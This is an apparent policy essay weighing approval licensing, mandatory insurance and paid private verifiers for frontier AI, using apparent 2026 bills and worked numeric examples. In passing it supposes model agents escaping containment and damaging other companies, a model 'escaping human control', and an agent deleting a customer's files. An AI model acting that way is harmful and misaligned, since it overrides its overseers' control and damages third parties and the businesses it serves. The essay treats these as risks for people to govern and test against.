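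The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the commerce secretary a stronger emergency power, to suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The bill went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

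Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and create true approval licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would forbid the release of an advanced model without approval, and that this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official.

### One model under both regimes

Suppose a new model would be worth $2 billion a year to society if nothing went wrong, and the developer would keep $1.5 billion of that as profit. In safety tests, the model helps some novices through difficult steps in making a dangerous virus, but the testers can't tell whether the help would be enough to matter. Half the experts put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, and the other half put it at 1 in 200. Three more months of testing would show which group is right.

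The expected harm is $100 million a year on the lower estimate and $5 billion on the higher one. If the two are equally likely to be right, the average is $2.55 billion.

| Decision | Expected value to society in the first year |
|---|---|
| Release now | −$550 million |
| Refuse for the whole year | $0 |
| Test for three months, then release only if the lower estimate is right | About $710 million |

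An official with the power to approve models could choose the best of these and order more tests. But the official's incentives might distort the decision. A wrong approval would lead to victims and a public inquiry, while few of the people who would have benefited from a wrongly refused model would ever know, even though society would lose $1.9 billion a year. A cautious official might therefore keep asking for tests after the question was settled. If politicians saw AI as a race with China, they might instead press the official to approve too soon.

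If the developer instead needed a $2 billion insurance policy, the insurer would expect to pay only about $5 million a year for this disaster, because the policy would cover at most $2 billion of a $1 trillion loss. The developer would pay the premium, $120 million to $200 million at the rates Trout reported, and release the model at once, since waiting three months would cost $375 million in profit. Even a developer with $200 billion of its own at stake would expect to lose at most $1 billion a year to the disaster, so it would still make money if the higher estimate were right.

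The result is different if testers are uncertain about a smaller accident. Suppose they can't tell whether the model's agents have a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 5 chance of escaping and doing $800 million of damage to other companies. The insurer would have to pay for all of it, so its expected payout is either $8 million or $160 million. It has a strong reason to find out which, and to refuse coverage until the developer improves its containment. Because the damage is below $1 billion, officials acting under Anthropic's draft could block the model over such an accident only if it also threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people.

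The virus case would also turn out differently under each of the bills, even if everyone had the same evidence.

| Rule | What happens while experts disagree |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The model waits for approval |
| Senate draft | The developer can release it unless the government blocks it, by a standard nobody has settled |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer can release it unless the government proves an imminent risk |
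| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer can release it, but the secretary could suspend it |
| Required insurance | The developer can release it once one insurer sells a policy |

Under the July text, a catastrophic risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", and it must also be foreseeable and material. A secretary could argue that a 1 in 200 chance of a pandemic qualifies. The two kinds of order could then delay the model for up to 135 days, long enough to finish the tests. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably lose in court because of the same uncertainty.

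### Who decides, and who pays for a mistake?

| | Approval licensing | Required insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officials, whom a court can overrule | An insurer, and a developer willing to pay its price |
| On what information | Whatever the law makes developers hand over, plus classified intelligence | Whatever the insurer demands before it will sell |
| Who pays for a wrong yes | The victims, and the developer if it is liable | The insurer up to its limit, then the developer, then the victims |
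| Who pays for a wrong no | The developer and the people its model would have helped | The same people, though the insurer also loses a premium |
| How fast the decision can change | At once in an emergency, but slowly for ordinary rules | At renewal, or after a change that requires a new assessment |
| Irreversible harm | Officials can prevent it, if they recognise the danger | The insurer cares only about the part it would pay for |

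Insurers have an advantage over officials because they lose money from mistakes in both directions. An insurer that charges a dangerous developer too little has to pay the claims, and one that turns away a safe developer loses the premium to a competitor. Officials don't lose money from either mistake, although they may lose their jobs or reputations.

Officials have better access to secrets than insurers do. An intelligence agency may know that a terrorist group is trying to make a particular virus, and it is unlikely to share that with an insurance company. Officials can also demand documents from every developer, while an insurer sees documents only from the developers that apply to it for coverage.

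Neither insurance nor approval is always faster. A new federal rule normally requires public notice and comment, which can take months or years, whereas an insurer can write a new condition into its next policy. In an emergency, however, an official with the power to suspend a model can act the same day, but an insurer would have to give notice before cancelling a policy.

### Shavell's four conditions

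Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* gives four considerations for deciding when a government should rely on liability and when it should regulate safety directly.

1. If companies know more than officials about the risks and the ways to reduce them, liability works better, because companies can choose their own precautions.
2. If companies couldn't pay for the harm, regulation works better.
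3. If companies would often escape a lawsuit, because the harm is spread over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace, regulation works better.
4. Liability is usually cheaper to administer, because courts act only after harm occurs, while regulators must supervise everyone.

The first consideration favours liability for frontier AI, but less than it would for an ordinary factory. Developers know far more than officials about their own models, but nobody knows how likely the worst disasters are, and a developer racing its competitors may not want to find out. An insurer also starts out knowing less than the developer, so replacing an official with an insurer doesn't by itself put the best-informed party in charge.

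The second and third factors favour regulation. Required insurance helps with the second by making more money available, but only up to the policy limit. It doesn't help with the third, because victims who can't trace the harm to a particular model can't claim on any policy.

The fourth consideration, the cost of supervision, matters less than usual because there are only a few frontier developers, whereas supervising millions of drivers or thousands of factories costs a great deal. Liability usually saves money because it requires action only after an accident. Required insurance also gives up much of that saving, because the insurer has to inspect every developer whether or not an accident ever happens.

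Shavell concluded that combining liability with regulation is often best. In a second 1984 article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, he showed that the official standard should usually be lower when the two are combined than when regulation is used alone. The standard sets a minimum for companies that liability wouldn't influence, and liability leads the others to exceed it. For AI, this suggests that regulators should set minimum precautions against disasters too large to insure, while insurance gives developers a reason to do more wherever an insurer would pay for the harm.

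### What if every insurer refuses?

If the law requires insurance and nobody will sell it, the developer has to stop, just as it would if an official had rejected its model. Weil thinks the system is working when a developer can't afford its premium. That view is reasonable if insurers have set a price that reflects the danger, but much less reasonable if they won't offer coverage at any price.

Insurers sometimes abandon whole industries for reasons unrelated to any one company's safety. Ball describes how uncertainty over American liability law made insurers panic in the 1980s. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, along with day care providers and town governments, found insurance unaffordable or couldn't get it. Under a strict insurance mandate, they would all have had to close. Congress eventually set up a programme to compensate people injured by vaccines, which kept the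 vaccine makers in business.

An official who blocks a model is accountable for the decision. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons, state what would end the order and notify Congress within three days. A court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary. An insurer could refuse coverage without meeting any of these requirements, whether because the tests looked bad, a hurricane season had used up its capital or its directors feared bad publicity, and the developer could not appeal.

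The legislators who made insurance compulsory would then be responsible for the ban, whether or not they intended it. They could reduce the problem by requiring insurers to give the regulator written reasons for each refusal. Officials would learn something about safety if the reasons concerned a developer's containment or security, but not if every insurer cited a shortage of capital.

In the second case, someone would need the power to suspend the requirement or provide coverage temporarily. That person would have to decide whether the uninsured developers were safe enough to continue, which is the judgment the scheme was meant to take away from officials. A compulsory pool would make such a crisis rarer, but if it could turn developers away, they would need a right to appeal.

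### Insurance alongside approval

The industries that supporters of required insurance cite as precedents also require safety approval. To launch a rocket, a company needs a government safety review as well as proof of coverage, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every insured reactor. Thomas concludes that insurance works best alongside regulation, but in his example, the nuclear industry had both insurance and direct regulation before 1979, and they failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.

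Weil objects to the nuclear approach partly because he believes the stricter rules that followed a 1974 law almost entirely stifled nuclear energy. He also argues that nobody could write rules that would make frontier AI safe. That is a reason to avoid detailed official safety rules, but it doesn't justify letting developers release a model that nobody can show to be safe, because an official can refuse a model without knowing how to fix it.

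Requiring both approval and insurance for every model would stop more dangerous models, but also more safe ones, than either requirement alone. Suppose officials and insurers each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 10 percent of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent of dangerous models get past both, but 19 percent of safe models fail at least one review. In practice their mistakes would overlap because both would rely on the same few tests, so the second review would catch fewer dangerous models than these figures suggest.

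A narrower combination would require approval only for models that might cause disasters too large to insure. Independent testers would look for a short list of abilities, such as helping novices make a dangerous virus or escaping human control. A model that clearly lacked them would need only insurance. If the tests found any of these abilities or were inconclusive, the model would also need approval from officials. In the virus example, officials could order the three months of tests that the insurer had no reason to demand. The insurer would still set the price of covering break-ins, fraud and other harm it could pay for.

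This is close to Weil's 2026 position, since he accepts public oversight of extreme risks. But he doesn't say whether officials should be able to refuse a model before release, and the virus example suggests they should. The drawback is that officials would have to judge safety after all, at least for the most dangerous models.

A combined law would also have to rule out approval as a defence in court. Ball notes that many states have given companies a defence if a federal regulator approved their product or they complied with the regulator's standards. If the same applied to AI, an approved developer might owe its victims nothing, and its insurer would lose most of its reason to care about the safety of models that officials had considered dangerous enough to review.

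Another combination would require insurance for all models and give officials only an emergency power to suspend a model, like the one in the FRONTIER Act. This would delay fewer releases. It would work if officials learned of the danger in time, but suspending a model can't recall published weights or a virus that someone has already released.

### Private verifiers as a third option

Independent verification organisations would do the technical work of approval outside government. The idea comes from "regulatory markets", a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield under which governments license private regulators and developers must hire one. Ball's version is voluntary, and a developer that submitted to a private body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

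California's SB 813 would have offered a similar bargain, letting developers earn protection from tort liability by meeting the standards of an accredited private organisation. Weil reports that the bill failed this session. He objects that such protection gives a developer reason to do only what earns the certificate. Like any safe harbour, it would also undermine required insurance.

Connecticut passed a milder version this spring. According to Weil, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot. Their certificates will help companies in court but won't fully protect them. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

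The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a verifier licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weil wants the insurance market to apply almost the same test, but the verifier would use its own judgment without putting its own money at risk.

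The verifier would report at least every six months and could see the developer's unedited records. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. The bill therefore splits approval between private experts, who assess the danger, and an official, who decides whether to act.

In return for federal oversight, the July text of Rep. Trahan's bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier developers' safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. A state that required insurers to inspect developers might have faced a challenge under the same clause. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version doesn't override stronger state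 laws.

### Do auditors grow lenient when developers pay them?

Weil compares verifiers chosen and paid by developers to the credit-rating agencies that judged the safety of mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies selling those investments paid for the ratings and could take their business to a more generous agency, so the agencies competed by being lenient.

The comparison with rating agencies may understate the problem for AI, because a large agency had many customers, while a verifier might have only two or three and would depend heavily on each. The problem is also no longer hypothetical, since Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

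Suppose a verifier has five customers, each worth $100 million in future profit, and finds a serious weakness at one of them. If it reports the weakness, there is a 30 percent chance that the developer will switch to another verifier, an expected loss of $30 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 2 percent chance that an accident will expose its leniency and it will lose its licence and all five customers, an expected loss of $10 million, so it makes more money by keeping quiet. An insurer with a $2 billion policy and the same profit at stake would expect to lose $40 million in claims if it kept quiet, so it does better by insisting on a repair.

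The insurer's advantage disappears if the accident is rare enough. If its chance were 1 in 1,000, the insurer would expect to pay only $2 million in claims and would have the same reason as the verifier to keep its customer happy. Weil concedes that for extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

Supporters of private verifiers would rely on government licensing to keep the verifiers honest. The July text requires verifiers to disclose their funding sources and show that they are independent of the AI industry. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't bury it. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had checked turned out not to meet the standard, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem. Congress's auditor would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

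Weil answers that an agency able to catch lenient verifiers would need nearly as much expertise as one that tested the models itself. Thomas similarly objects that, in regulatory markets, officials would have to run their own tests to check the auditors' results. But the agency could make leniency risky by retesting only a few models at random, as tax authorities audit only some returns.

Another reply is to let someone other than the developer choose the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their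 readings. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment supports Weil's diagnosis but weakens his case that insurance is the solution, since the auditors became more honest without bearing any of the losses. AI is harder to audit than a chimney, because a second tester can't check an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by repeating a measurement. Still, the FRONTIER Act could adopt the central payment and assignment of auditors with few other changes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in asking senators for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026), and this system would be one way to provide them.

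Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical products. Weil argues that its history supports the case for insurance. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and he thinks the system still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt.

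By Weil's own reasoning, verifiers that developers pay could do well at preventing harm to the developers' customers. A business won't want an AI agent that deletes its files, and a certificate is worthless to the developer if customers stop trusting it. Customers put much less pressure on verifiers to prevent harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack, so the case for insurance is stronger there.

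Weil's objection is much stronger because of a clause in the July text that would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over any catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier would owe nothing. This might persuade more firms to enter the business, but it removes even the ordinary legal risk that accountants and engineers face.

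Weil says Congress could connect verification to insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act. The amendment would need to be substantial. Read literally, the clause protecting verifiers could let an insurer that also acted as a verifier escape claims on its own policy after a catastrophe. The independence rule could also disqualify a mutual owned by the developers, the insurer Trout prefers. A simpler change would keep the two roles apart, with the insurer choosing and paying the verifier and losing money if the verifier is wrong.

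### Would private oversight weaken the government's?

If insurers or verifiers examine every frontier model, legislators may see little reason to pay for government experts who can do the same. Private firms would also compete with the government for the few people qualified to do this work, and could offer higher salaries. In an emergency, the government might then have the legal power to suspend a model but nobody able to judge whether it should.

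Weil's plan could make this worse. The government would need its best experts for the extreme risks that insurers left to it, but the system for handling all other risks would give it no reason to hire them.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends an approach that depends on the government building expertise quickly. At first, the law would set broad principles for safe development, and regulators and outside experts would closely watch how developers applied them. As regulators learned more, they would replace some principles with specific rules. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If so, the government could begin with a fairly small group of experts, but it would have to begin soon.

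Private oversight can coexist with public oversight. Thomas describes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its industry-funded budget of $1.3 billion is almost as large as that of the government agency that supervises it. The agency still approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Thomas wants the same arrangement for AI, in which developers would help write the rules and a new agency would have the final say. Ball doubts that Congress would fund an AI regulator properly, but acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes hired capable staff.

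A law requiring insurance could fund public expertise through a levy on premiums. If five developers each paid $150 million a year in premiums, a 5 percent levy would raise $37.5 million. The government could spend it on its own testers, who would recheck some of the insurers' assessments and examine dangers that premiums don't reflect. Their budget wouldn't depend on Congress's yearly decisions, and they would learn about each new model without waiting for an emergency.
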